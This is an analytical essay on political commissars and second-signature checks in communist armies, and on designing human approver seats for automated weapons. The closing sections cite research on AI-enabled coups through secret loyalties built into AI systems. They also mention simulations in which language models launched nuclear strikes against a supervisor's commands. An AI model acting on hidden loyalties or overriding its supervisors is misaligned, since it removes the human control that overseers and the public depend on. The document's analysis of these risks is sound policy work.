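In late 2024, around the time of Miao's suspension, *PLA Daily* ran articles urging senior officers to uphold collective leadership. Some commentators abroad read them as veiled dissent, perhaps with Zhang Youxia behind it. There is some basis for this reading, since Chinese officials have often criticised leaders indirectly, and praise for collective decisions is awkward in an army whose chairman decides alone.

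The articles are weak evidence of a revolt, because collective leadership is official doctrine for every party committee below the CMC. Advice that generals consult their committees may be aimed at the generals themselves. A commissar who dominates his committee can hand out promotions as he likes, so a leadership alarmed by Miao's case had an obvious reason to print such advice. By July 2025 the same newspaper was publishing calls for political officers to carry out the Chairman Responsibility System more strictly, and in January 2026 it led the attack on Zhang. Dissenters could have controlled the newspaper for a while and then lost it, but that remains a guess without an article that applied collective leadership to the CMC itself, or some sign that the editors were punished for what they printed.

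### Checking the checkers

The *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (People's Daily Online, 2026, in English), from the October meeting, claims that the party has removed "serious dangers" hidden within the military. Five weeks later the CMC issued more rules on choosing and supervising officers. A *PLA Daily* commentary conceded that political loyalty was still "difficult" to assess, especially in "two-faced" officers who hide their motives. It attributed this to vague criteria, infrequent checks and limited tools, according to RTP's Portuguese report *China revê critérios de promoção militar para reforçar lealdade política*. The commentary proposed watching officers over time, on and off duty, in public and in private, and comparing the results with audits and inspections. A second commentary, quoted by the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, called for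 more use of data and digital tools in personnel work.

Better tools may catch more bribery, which leaves traces in bank accounts and property records. Loyalty is harder to judge, because a loyal officer and a careful disloyal one behave alike until loyalty requires a sacrifice. The disloyal officer may even make a better impression, since he has more to hide. Once officers' careers depend on reports of their loyalty, people will offer money or favours for good ones.

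Every layer of oversight can itself be corrupted. The party posts a commissar beside a general because it doubts the general. If it also doubts the commissar, it can send an inspector, but the commissar then has a reason to bribe the inspector. Another layer helps most when its members have different loyalties and weaknesses from the people they inspect, but Zhang Shengmin rose through the political officers' ranks before he investigated them. Stalin faced the same problem in 1937, when he purged the commissars while restoring their powers.

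Someone has to go unchecked, and under the Chairman Responsibility System it is the chairman. This makes sense for a check on loyalty to the party's centre, which Tang takes to mean loyalty to Xi himself, but it is a bad arrangement for a check on force. If the chairman gives an unlawful or reckless order, the inspectors below him can all do their jobs well and still have no reason to stop it.

Xi has added inspectors and reduced the number of people whose consent counts. Inspectors judge officers, often long after the event, but do not approve operations, so they can't replace a CMC member who might have spoken up before the troops moved. If a general asked today for the CMC to meet and discuss an order, as Xu did in 1989, the meeting would consist of two men, one of them would have to approve it, and the request might be held against the general.

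Snape doubts that emptying the CMC has crippled decision-making at the top. In her view, the system had already left members less able to constrain the chairman, while the reforms had moved operational expertise to the theatre commands and built new channels to keep him informed. She is probably right that the purge continued a trend. But several theatre commands now have acting leaders, and she acknowledges that outsiders don't know whether the channels work. The channels depend on officers being willing to report bad news to a chairman who has removed most of his senior generals.

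The new rules may also make it easier to get around an officer who refuses. In five of the case studies that accompanied the 2025 regulations, political officers took part in or led front-line training and operations, and some took over command posts. Tang expects this to give units more leaders who can carry on if one is lost. They could carry on equally well without a general who, like Xu, did not want to take part.

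Distrust may also hold the army back for now, because a leader who doubts his generals and the political officers who vouch for them has a reason to put off a major war. The delay would spare lives while it lasted, but it would end once he had filled the empty posts with officers he trusted.

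## Copies of the system in other states and the record on coups

The Chinese party has had trouble with its own political officers, but no general has ever overthrown it. Several parties that copied the Soviet or Chinese system also ruled for decades without a successful coup. Preventing coups was one of the jobs these parties gave political officers, and the officers may be the reason none succeeded.

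### Soviet and Western clients, 1946 to 2010

*The Durability of Client Regimes* (Casey, 2020) compares all the autocratic client regimes of the postwar period according to which great power sponsored them. Casey found that Soviet sponsorship reduced a regime's risk of collapse, while sponsorship by the United States, France or Britain had no association with survival.

Small differences in yearly risk add up over time. In an invented example, a regime with a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year has about a 36 percent chance of lasting 20 years, compared with about 67 percent if the yearly risk is 2 percent.

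Casey argues that the Soviet Union made its clients adopt effective methods of preventing coups, while the Western powers did not. In *Up in Arms* (2024), he adds that the Americans encouraged their clients to build strong, independent armies like the American one, and that these armies often seized power. The Soviets wanted the army to be subordinate to the regime. He concludes that subservient armies keep autocrats in power, and that foreign aid by itself does not.

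Coups are a sensible place to look for the difference, because most dictators who lose power lose it to people close to them. *Personalist Dictatorship and Political Roles of the Military in North Korea* (Woo 2024) cites political scientist Milan Svolik's count of 316 dictators between 1946 and 2008. Regime insiders removed 205 of them, while popular uprisings or public pressure brought down 62. The insiders included civilians as well as soldiers, but a ruler who can keep his generals obedient has dealt with much of the danger.

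It is harder to say how much of this the political officers achieved. Casey mainly compares patrons, and the Soviets had more than one method to pass on. At home they combined political deputies with KGB informers and party control of promotions. If a client copied all three and had no coups, that does not show which of them mattered. Taiwan complicates the comparison further because it was an American client whose army had political officers.

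The Soviet model also did not require a second signature on orders in these years, because political deputies had replaced the commissars in 1942. Some client states may have given their own political officers more power than the Soviet deputies had, but Casey's result is better evidence for surveillance and party control of careers than for shared approval of orders.

### Revolutions, patrons and hidden plots

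A party that has won a revolutionary war usually starts with an army of its own supporters, and it often has commissars as well. The army might stay loyal whether or not the commissars do anything. In *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (2020), Lachapelle, Levitsky, Way and Casey examined authoritarian regimes from 1900 to 2015 and found that those born of violent social revolution were unusually durable. They argued that such regimes tend to face severe military threats early, which leave them with united parties and loyal security forces.

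The Soviet-backed rulers of Ethiopia and Afghanistan had come to power through military coups, in 1974 and 1978, rather than by winning a revolutionary war. Both armies adopted political officers on the Soviet pattern. In May 1989 senior Ethiopian officers tried to overthrow Mengistu Haile Mariam while he was abroad, and in March 1990 the Afghan defence minister, Shahnawaz Tanai, attempted a coup against President Najibullah. Both attempts failed, which fits Casey's argument, but the political officers had not prevented plots at the top of either army. Tanai also belonged to a rival faction of the ruling party, so in Afghanistan party membership had brought the party's quarrels into the army.

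Soviet clients may also have had fewer coups partly because plotters expected the Soviet Union to intervene. It invaded Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 to keep control of its allies, and any officer plotting in Eastern Europe afterwards had to consider that it might send troops again. Casey's comparison deals with part of this explanation, since Western clients also had foreign backing and did not last longer because of it. But the United States was sometimes willing to let a client fall. In 1963 it let South Vietnam's generals know that it would not obstruct a coup against President Ngo Dinh Diem, and the generals overthrew and killed him.

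Patrons also choose whom to sponsor. If Moscow preferred regimes with disciplined parties, and Western governments often rescued unstable ones, the Soviet clients would have lasted longer anyway. Woo cites work by Jennifer Gandhi and Adam Przeworski suggesting that autocrats survive longer when a legislature gives them rules for sharing power. A ruling party may do something similar by offering ambitious men a career, whether or not each regiment has a political officer.

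A simple comparison is also biased in the other direction, because rulers who fear their officers are the most likely to appoint commissars, as Stalin did in 1937. Armies with commissars may therefore have been more prone to coups to begin with, which would make the commissars look less effective than they were.

A successful coup is difficult to hide, so figures on regime collapse should be fairly reliable. Failed plots are much easier to conceal. The Soviet government never acknowledged the mutiny on the *Storozhevoy*, and researchers who count coup attempts will probably miss more of them in closed states than in open ones. They may also count some that never happened, because leaders invent plots to justify purges. Measuring regime collapse instead avoids most of this problem, but it does not distinguish a regime whose officers never plotted from one that caught every plotter in time.

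Casey is probably right that Soviet methods made successful coups rarer. Foreign aid alone does not easily explain the contrast between patrons, and the Ethiopian and Afghan cases suggest that revolutionary origins do not fully explain it either. How much the political officers contributed remains uncertain, and comparing patrons is not a good way to find out.

### North Korea's signature rule

North Korea's copy of the system is the one most often said to include a second signature. According to Woo, military operations there require the signatures of both the field commander and the political commissar. He describes three hierarchies inside the army: party committees make the important decisions, commissars carry them out and evaluate the commanders, and the general staff directs the commanders. He thinks this reduced the commanders to agents of the party committees.

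For the signature, he cites only his own earlier article, *Songun Politics and the Political Weakness of the Military in North Korea* (2016). He does not quote a regulation or an order bearing two signatures, or explain what happens if the commissar refuses to sign.

Other descriptions make the rule plausible. The Federation of American Scientists' *Military Organization* reports that the army has a dual command structure. NK Leadership Watch (2018) describes political officers down to company level who keep commanders under active surveillance. Kim (2022), in *Analysis of Organizational System of NK People's Army*, calls the army's party committee its highest leading organ. As a former North Korean diplomat, Kim knows the state from the inside, but he would rarely have seen how a division issued its orders. An army could have all these features without requiring a commissar's signature.

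The older literature on North Korea's army is weak evidence. *金日成の軍隊建設と政治統制制度の構築* (Nakagawa 2025), a Japanese study of how Kim Il Sung built and controlled the army, points out that South Korea restricted access to material on communist countries until the late 1980s. The few researchers who could work on the North's army relied mainly on defectors and on information from the intelligence services and the defence ministry. They often didn't cite their sources, which makes it hard to separate accurate information from doubtful claims. Japanese researchers then depended on their work for years, so several books that agree may all rely on the same defector.

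Research improved greatly in the 1990s, when scholars began to use documents captured in the Korean War and interviews with former members of the North Korean army living in China and the former Soviet Union. But the captured documents date from before 1954, and many officers with Soviet or Chinese ties lost their posts in the purges of the late 1950s. This evidence is therefore strongest for the years before the commissars gained their present role.

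Commanders or commissars who had signed operational orders and later defected could still settle whether the signature rule exists. An ordinary soldier can describe political lessons and informers from experience, but he probably never saw the paperwork for an attack. On present evidence the rule is likely but unproven, and the details of how it works are too uncertain to rely on heavily.

### The North Korean generals of 1968

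North Korea's explanation for the origin of its commissar system could be read as a case for restraint. In January 1968 North Korean commandos tried to kill the South Korean president in Seoul, and two days later the navy seized the American intelligence ship *Pueblo*. More raids on the South followed and failed. North Korea officially blamed military hardliners for the attacks on the South. If that were true, the party would have strengthened its political officers partly to stop generals from using force recklessly.

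고명균 (2015), in *1960년대 후반 북한의 군사모험주의와 당·군 관계 변화*, complains that many South Korean scholars have simply repeated the official reasons. Officially, the regime blames the hardliners for the operations that failed but says little about their part in the capture of the *Pueblo*, which it celebrates. Given how the army's chain of command worked, 고명균 finds it unreasonable to treat the attacks of 1968 as the work of a few wayward officers. It is still unknown who had the final say over the attacks.

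The charges against the generals also suggest that restraint was not the reason for their removal. Suh, in *Arms and the Hammer and Sickle*, counts about ten of the highest-ranking generals who lost their posts in 1969, including the defence minister, Kim Chang-bong, and the chief of staff, Choe Kwang. At a meeting that January, a fellow general reportedly accused them of nepotism, refusing the party's instructions and wasting supplies. They were also accused of failing to dig tunnels and building some underground bases in unsafe areas, and the defence minister's circle was accused of running a number of regiments like a private army. Suh warns that he had no original documents to confirm the charges. The charges he reports do not include needless killing.

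Nakagawa's *金正日の軍隊掌握過程* traces the investigation back to June 1968, when Kim Jong Il, the leader's son and later his successor, told an officer in the army's political bureau to look into the defence minister and another general. Kim called the generals' discharge of certain soldiers an "anti-party" act. The officer published this recollection in 1992, when Kim was heir to the country and his followers had good reason to credit him with foresight. But in this account, too, the dispute was over control of personnel.

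Better documents on the purge are now available. North Korea has never published Kim Il Sung's closing speech to the January 1969 meeting, but Miyamoto has translated it. *Record of Conversation conducted by Col. Białek with USSR Military Attaché* (Białek, 1969), a Polish document, records a Soviet colonel's account from that April. He said the former defence minister was now a private and the former chief of staff was "training" at a military university.

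That conversation took place two weeks after North Korean fighters shot down an American EC-121 reconnaissance plane, killing all 31 men aboard. Suh attributes the attack to the generals' wish to prove their prowess, but the meeting that concluded the purge had ended three months before the attack. Perhaps the new commissars were not yet at their posts. Still, removing the supposed adventurers did not stop the attacks. In November 2010, when political officers had long been established throughout the army, North Korean artillery shelled the South Korean island of Yeonpyeong and killed two marines and two civilians.

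The system has a much better record of keeping the army loyal. No coup has succeeded in North Korea, and the army stood by the Kim family through the loss of Soviet support and the famine of the 1990s. This is evidence against the idea that Soviet backing alone kept the army loyal. Woo attributes the loyalty mostly to the army's sense of its own mission, which grew out of Kim Il Sung's guerrilla group and the purges of his rivals. If he is right, the commissars helped maintain a loyalty that had other origins.

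### Vietnam without commissars, 1982 to 2005

Vietnam comes closer to an experiment, because the same party governed the same army with commissars, then without them, then with them again. In December 1982 the Politburo adopted a resolution introducing one-man command, and political deputies replaced the commissars. Vietnam was then a close Soviet ally and on hostile terms with China, so its choice of the Soviet arrangement over the Chinese one is not surprising.

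A second resolution, in July 2005, restored commissars in the larger units and their junior counterparts in the smaller ones. It combined these posts with one-man command, which it did not formally abolish. The party presented both the removal of the commissars and their return as ways to perfect its leadership of the army. Vietnamese military writers who defend the restoration often warn that hostile forces want to "depoliticise" the army, meaning to separate it from the party.

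No coup attempt is known from the 22 years in between. The party evidently kept the army loyal without an officer of equal standing beside each commander, which suggests that the commissar's extra authority added little protection against a coup. The Soviet army's long obedience under political deputies also suggests this. Vietnam does not show that an army would stay loyal with no party presence, because the Vietnamese party still had political deputies, party organisations in the units and control of promotions, and it had won its revolutionary war.

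### What survival figures leave out

All this evidence is about whether armies stayed loyal to their rulers, and it does not show that they killed fewer civilians. In June 1988 Ethiopian aircraft bombed the market town of Hawzen, in the rebel region of Tigray, and killed more than a thousand people. In a study of regime survival, 1988 counts only as a year in which Mengistu's government did not fall. The same is true of 1989 in China, when the army killed civilians in Beijing.

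Preventing coups could protect civilians or endanger them. Coups and the fighting that follows them kill people, so preventing them may save some lives. But a ruler who trusts his army can risk sending it against a crowd, whereas one who fears his generals may not want their tanks in the capital. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to compare how many civilians armies killed under similar regimes with and without political officers. They would also need to know which of those officers could refuse an order, because a political deputy who can only report his commander may make a coup less likely without being able to stop a massacre.

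## Approver seats over automated weapons

All the armies compared here were made up of people, and a ruler who wanted to use one against a crowd needed many of them to obey. In 1989 the leaders in Beijing easily bypassed Xu Qinxian, but they still needed thousands of soldiers to drive, march and shoot. The 28th Group Army's column stopped at Muxidi and withdrew.

Suppose the general in the invented square commands several hundred armed drones and ground robots instead of a regiment. He writes the order, the approver consents, and the machines carry it out. The mechanics and programmers who prepared them may have finished weeks earlier without knowing about the square, so the approver may be the last person able to refuse.

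Automating weapons could make an order much less likely to be stopped, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. If an order passes through ten people, each of whom independently has a 5 percent chance of stopping it, it fails about 40 percent of the time. If machines take over nine of the ten jobs, it fails 5 percent of the time. The first figure is probably too high for a real army, because leaders can replace people who refuse. But leaders also can't be sure in advance how many soldiers will refuse, and such doubt helped prevent an assault in Moscow in 1991.

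Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch point out in *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) that armies are still far from replacing whole regiments, though autonomous drones and ground robots have become important in Ukraine. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who seized power in the past needed many others to cooperate, and that advanced AI could do much of that work instead. They see three main dangers: AI systems loyal to one leader, secret loyalties built into a system, and a small group's exclusive access to the most capable systems. The plotters could be heads of government, officers or the executives of an AI company.

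Political officers would offer little protection against a coup by the head of government, because parties placed them beside generals to protect the people at the top. A secret loyalty could also be harder to detect than the disillusionment of an officer like Valery Sablin, which his superiors missed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a broader study of very rapid AI progress, likewise lists takeover by whoever controls the most advanced AI as a separate danger from takeover by AI itself. These forecasts depend on machines becoming much more capable and dependable.

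### Who approves automated weapons today

The main American rule on autonomy in weapon systems is the Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. According to DoD ManTech, the department's manufacturing technology programme, the directive is meant to keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" in any decision to use force.

Some autonomous weapons also need a senior review before formal development and another before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must sign both times, joined by the under secretary for research at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), a modified weapon needs new signatures if its algorithms, missions or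 targets differ substantially from those already approved.

These officials approve a type of weapon before anyone knows where it will fight. An order to send approved machines into a square would go down the ordinary chain of command. The president nominates all four officials, subject to Senate confirmation, and can remove them. The deputy secretary of defence, another presidential appointee, can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

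In 2019 a department spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* treats this as strong evidence of rigour, since no office had tried to get the signatures. Breaking Defense (2023) suggested that either no proposed weapon had qualified or officials had granted waivers. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the waiver a significant loophole. A review that nobody has failed could be strict or easy to avoid, and the same problem arises with Chinese party committees that have no recorded refusals. Congress has since made it easier to find out whether the weapons review is being avoided, by enacting a provision on notification of waivers, which the AGORA database of AI laws lists as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

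In June 2026 President Trump ordered the directive updated within 90 days and reviewed every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline passed in early September, but no new version seems to have become public by early December. The memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". It doesn't name anyone to decide, before a weapon acts, whether the objective is lawful.

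Trump also directed agencies to ensure that no company can disable or block an AI system on which American forces depend. A few months earlier, the AI company Anthropic had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with "unprecedented coercive actions", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Although there is a good case against letting an unelected private firm switch off weapons in wartime, a supplier is one of the few parties whose consent the person giving the order does not control. Agencies must now use several suppliers, which would make a reluctant one easier to replace.

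American targeting doctrine may be moving away from prior approval. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished revision from April 2026 that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Under the system the revision envisions, an attack would go ahead if the human monitor was distracted or undecided, whereas a countersignature requirement would block it until the approver agreed.

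Approvers of counter-drone equipment already have to work harder to refuse than to agree. Under a memo Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September, a rejected request needs a signed explanation and goes to a joint task force. Commanders must also weigh the risk of delay (ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). The memo leaves the rules on using such equipment unchanged, and shooting down drones seldom endangers a crowd. The signed explanations could help a later inquiry understand why someone refused.

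Hegseth also wants a combatant command for autonomous warfare, and on 30 September he ordered officials to prepare a path to one by October 2027. The Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Confirmation would let senators approve or reject the commander, but not the commander's orders. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on new guidance for the project in December.

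Countries discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Their group of experts had a mandate to report to the treaty's 2026 review conference on elements of a possible agreement. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) recounts that the parties have affirmed human responsibility for such weapons and agreed that the weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command and control. Both principles are compatible with almost any choice of approver, including a party committee or a president with one loyal general, since each is a human chain of command.

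China's official position is that the party commands the military through the CMC, but how this applies to automated weapons is less clear. Wortzel (2024) writes in *The PLA and Mission Command* that commissars, senior leaders and ordinary soldiers must increasingly follow central orders and depend on automated decision-making. This is the interpretation of a retired US Army colonel, not Chinese policy. He also discusses a 2022 article in which four Chinese officers praised the Western practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them choose how. Wortzel thinks the party's distrust of independent judgement makes this practice almost impossible to adopt. If he is right, automated weapons may appeal to the party because they can react quickly without requiring trust in a junior officer's initiative.

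### The arithmetic of two approvers

Adding a second approver can increase or reduce restraint, depending on whether both must agree or either can act alone. As an invented example, suppose two officers would each independently refuse an unlawful order with a probability of 0.2. If both must agree, they block the order when at least one refuses, which happens 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36 percent of the time. If either can act alone, they block it only when both refuse, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the time.

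Now suppose that both officers must agree, but the leadership picks the second for his loyalty, and he would refuse only 2 percent of the time. He also reports on the first officer, who becomes more careful and would now refuse 10 percent of the time. The order goes out 0.9 × 0.98, or about 88 percent, of the time, so the two men block it about 12 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for one officer with nobody watching him. The second officer would need to refuse about 11 percent of the time to make up for the first officer's added caution.

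Replacing officers who refuse weakens the check similarly. Suppose that both officers would again refuse with a probability of 0.2, but the leadership can replace each of them once with someone equally likely to refuse. Each seat then has a 4 percent chance of blocking the order, and the two together have about an 8 percent chance, compared with 20 percent for a single officer who cannot be replaced.

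The 36 percent in the first example also depends on the officers deciding independently. If both always believe the same report and reach the same conclusion, they block the order 20 percent of the time, the same as one officer alone.

No one knows how often real officers would refuse such an order, and the rate surely varies with the order. But the calculations show that the choice of the second officer and his effect on the first can matter more than his formal veto.

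### What a seat would need to check force

One way to design an approver seat is to ask how a leader who wanted an unlawful attack on the square would get past the approver. The easiest way would be to pick the approver. The appointment should therefore belong to a body that does not give the orders, such as a court or a legislature that needs opposition votes to make it. Senate confirmation only partly meets this condition, because the president still picks the candidate and his party may control the Senate.

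A leader who can't choose the approver may still be able to dismiss him. A fixed term would help, with removal only for misconduct and only by a body outside the chain of command. The post should probably also be the holder's last in the armed forces, because an approver who hopes for promotion has a reason to please the people who decide it, even if they can't fire him.

The leader could also leave the approver in office and send the order through someone else, as headquarters did in 1989 with Xu's commissar. A ban on substitution means the weapons must not act without consent from that particular seat. The approver will sometimes be ill or asleep, so there has to be a deputy, who needs the same protections, or the leader could just wait until the deputy is on duty.

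The approver also needs to be able to refuse an order because it is unlawful. Trotsky's commissars, by contrast, could countermand an operational order only if they suspected counter-revolution. Refusing unlawful orders is a narrower power than refusing unwise ones, but the law still forbids a good deal. In war, as *Law at the Speed of AI* explains, an attacker must distinguish military targets from civilians, follow the rule of proportionality and take feasible precautions. The policing and human rights rules that govern force against a crowd at home are usually stricter. The power to refuse unlawful orders does little where the leader can rewrite the law overnight or tell the courts what it means.

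An approver who knows the law may still have the facts wrong. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) recounts the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel on warning duty in September 1983. His computers reported five American missiles, one after another. Petrov was supposed to notify the leadership, but he distrusted the system and declared a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missiles.

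Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory but give their own views, regard this as disobedience. They ask whether military AI systems that control dangerous weapons can permit such disobedience. They suggest that if this would be too risky, one must question whether to build such systems at all.

An approver seat is a partial answer because it makes some refusals part of the procedure. An approver who refused on legal grounds would be following instructions, whereas Petrov had to break his. But no rule can list in advance every good reason to stop an attack, so an approver would still sometimes be right to disobey. Petrov's disobedience served the Soviet leaders as well as everyone else, because they did not want a nuclear war over a false alarm. When leaders know exactly what they are ordering, even an approver with excellent information may find it much harder to refuse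 than Petrov did.

An approver needs good information from a source other than the system that proposes the target. Jungherr and colleagues summarise research showing that people who monitor automated systems can lose track of the situation and find it harder to intervene. They add that a human must be able to understand the system, watch it in real time, step in and answer for the result. An approver who sees only a map with targets marked in red will probably approve them. Arkhipov, on the submarine's tower, could see the American signal lamp himself. An approver for the square would need live pictures from an independent source and a telephone line to the police on the spot.

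Finally, a lasting record makes it harder to hide pressure on the approver. In 1989 Xu received his order orally, and officers in the Soviet Union's last years received some of theirs by telephone. The approver could write down the reasons for each decision, sign it, and send a sealed copy to a court or a legislative committee within a day. The seal would protect military secrets for a while, and the person who gave the order would not hold the only copy. The record would also expose an approver who consented to everything.

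None of the communist armies met all these conditions, so the conditions are drawn from failures, and no known success confirms them. Arkhipov seems to have stopped Savitsky with almost no formal protection, so the conditions are not necessary for stopping a mistake that everyone would regret. They matter more when a leader wants the attack and has time to persuade or pressure the approver.

The American senior review partly meets some of these conditions. Reviewers can refuse on legal grounds, and the law on waivers creates a record. But the president can remove the reviewers, the deputy secretary can bypass them, and they do not see individual orders. The closest existing model may be the judge who approves a police search. In many countries the police cannot dismiss the judge, who rules on whether the search is lawful and leaves a record. But judges often have little information beyond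 what the police tell them, and they approve most requests.

A machine could also hold the approver's seat, or at least object to orders. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026), Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues argue that letting a machine refuse an order is meaningless unless it can give considered reasons. They also accept that machines will sometimes be wrong, so operators should sometimes reject the refusal. This seems sensible for a household robot, but the operator who rejects a weapon's refusal may be the person giving the unlawful order. Whoever trains the machine also decides what it will refuse, which amounts to appointing the approver. A machine's objection could still be useful if it went automatically to a human approver and into the record.

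### Delay, obstruction and elected governments

A ship's crew can't wait for a second approval when a missile is thirty seconds away. Military planners expect more decisions to become this fast, and the revised American doctrine says the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". If the other side's machines fire at once, the time an approver takes to think could lose the battle.

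This objection seems right for defence against incoming weapons, and such systems should be exempt. The American directive already exempts some supervised defensive weapons from senior review. The objection is much weaker for planned attacks, and weakest when the target is a crowd that has been in a square for a week. Speed can also make decisions riskier. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the twentieth century running ten times faster, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. It cites Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real decisions, as believing that a choice made within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier.

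The exemption would be hard to keep narrow. Chinese commanders are already allowed to act without a vote in an emergency, and the limits are vague. A general could describe a crowd with stones as an attack on his robots. Designers would also have to decide what the machines do when an enemy cuts the link to the approver. A reasonable rule would let them keep intercepting missiles but not start a new attack on people.

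Approvers will also block some lawful orders. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each approver wrongly refuses 5 percent of them. If two approvers must both agree, they would block nearly 10 percent, which might be unbearable for a commander who issues a hundred orders a day. A panel of three that decides by majority would wrongly block less than 1 percent, but it would also outvote a member who has the courage to refuse an unlawful order alone. If each member had a 20 percent chance of refusing an unlawful order, the panel would block it about 10 percent of the time, half as often as a single approver. If each had a 60 percent chance, the panel would block it 65 percent of the time, slightly more often than a single approver. A panel therefore works best when its members usually judge correctly.

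An approver might also obstruct a lawful government on purpose. Stalin withheld his signature in 1920 because he preferred a different campaign, and an approver today could try to trade his consent for a promotion or a change of policy. He might even help a general seize power. To limit this, the approver should be able to withhold consent but not to launch or redirect a weapon. He should have to give a legal reason for each refusal, and a court should be able to overrule him within hours. Overruling him differs from substitution as long as the court does not depend on the person who wants the order sent. The approver and a commander could still plot together, so it helps if they come from different institutions and do not choose each other.

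Some people will object to letting any official defy an elected government. They would have the approver only make sure that weapons obey elected civilians. The White House memorandum links public trust in the armed forces to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" that begins with the democratic process. Officers who thought they knew better than elected leaders have carried out many coups. An unelected approver who vetoed wars he thought foolish would pose the same problem on a smaller scale.

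This is a good reason to limit refusals to unlawful orders and to leave questions of wisdom to the government. But loyalty to elected civilians doesn't tell the approver what to do when a president loses an election and orders the machines to keep him in office. The approver would need the law to decide who the lawful president was. Soviet officers faced a similar question in August 1991, when their defense minister joined a plot against the president. A loyalty check also doesn't help if the lawful president orders the machines to fire on peaceful protesters.

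A democracy probably needs both checks, and it could assign them to different officers. One would confirm that an order came from the lawful authority, which protects against rogue generals and forged messages. The other would decide whether the order was lawful. A legislature could create the second seat by statute, so that elected civilians would be binding themselves and their successors, as they do when they set up courts.

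Voters might support approver seats over automated weapons. Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, in January 2026. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular of six military uses of AI in every country, and support fell as automation increased. But the respondents did not reject military AI in general, and people who want a human in control may not want that human to be able to refuse the president.

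### Where the comparison with commissars fails

Parties appointed commissars because they doubted the loyalty of officers. A drone has no career or class background that would give a party reason to doubt it, but the people who build it, update its software and give it orders could still be disloyal. A modern loyalty check would therefore have to cover engineers as well as generals. AI may also disobey in ways of its own. Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations in which language models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. The experience of commissars is of little help with this problem, because they relied on persuading people, reporting them or threatening their careers.

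Commissars also lived with their units, so they knew how the soldiers felt and could tell a commander that the men would not fire on a crowd. An approver of automated weapons may sit far away and have no soldiers whose mood he can report. He may be freer from the unit's anger or fear, but he loses one of the best practical arguments for restraint, that the troops might refuse. If he has to approve hundreds of targets a day, he will have much less time for each than a commissar had for an order to move a division.

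The historical record also comes from one-party states, where courts took direction from the party and a political officer who refused an order on legal grounds had no independent body to appeal to. An approver in a country with independent courts and a free press might refuse more often than any commissar did. The commissars' record is a warning about how leaders can take control of a second approval, but it cannot show how often a well-protected approver would refuse.

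A paper countersignature worked only if soldiers ignored orders that lacked one. Engineers can build a weapon that stays locked until the approver enters a cryptographic key, which would make the rule harder to break on impulse. But anyone who can rewrite the weapon's software can remove the lock, perhaps in thousands of machines at once and without telling the approver, so the approver would have to consent to software updates as well as orders.
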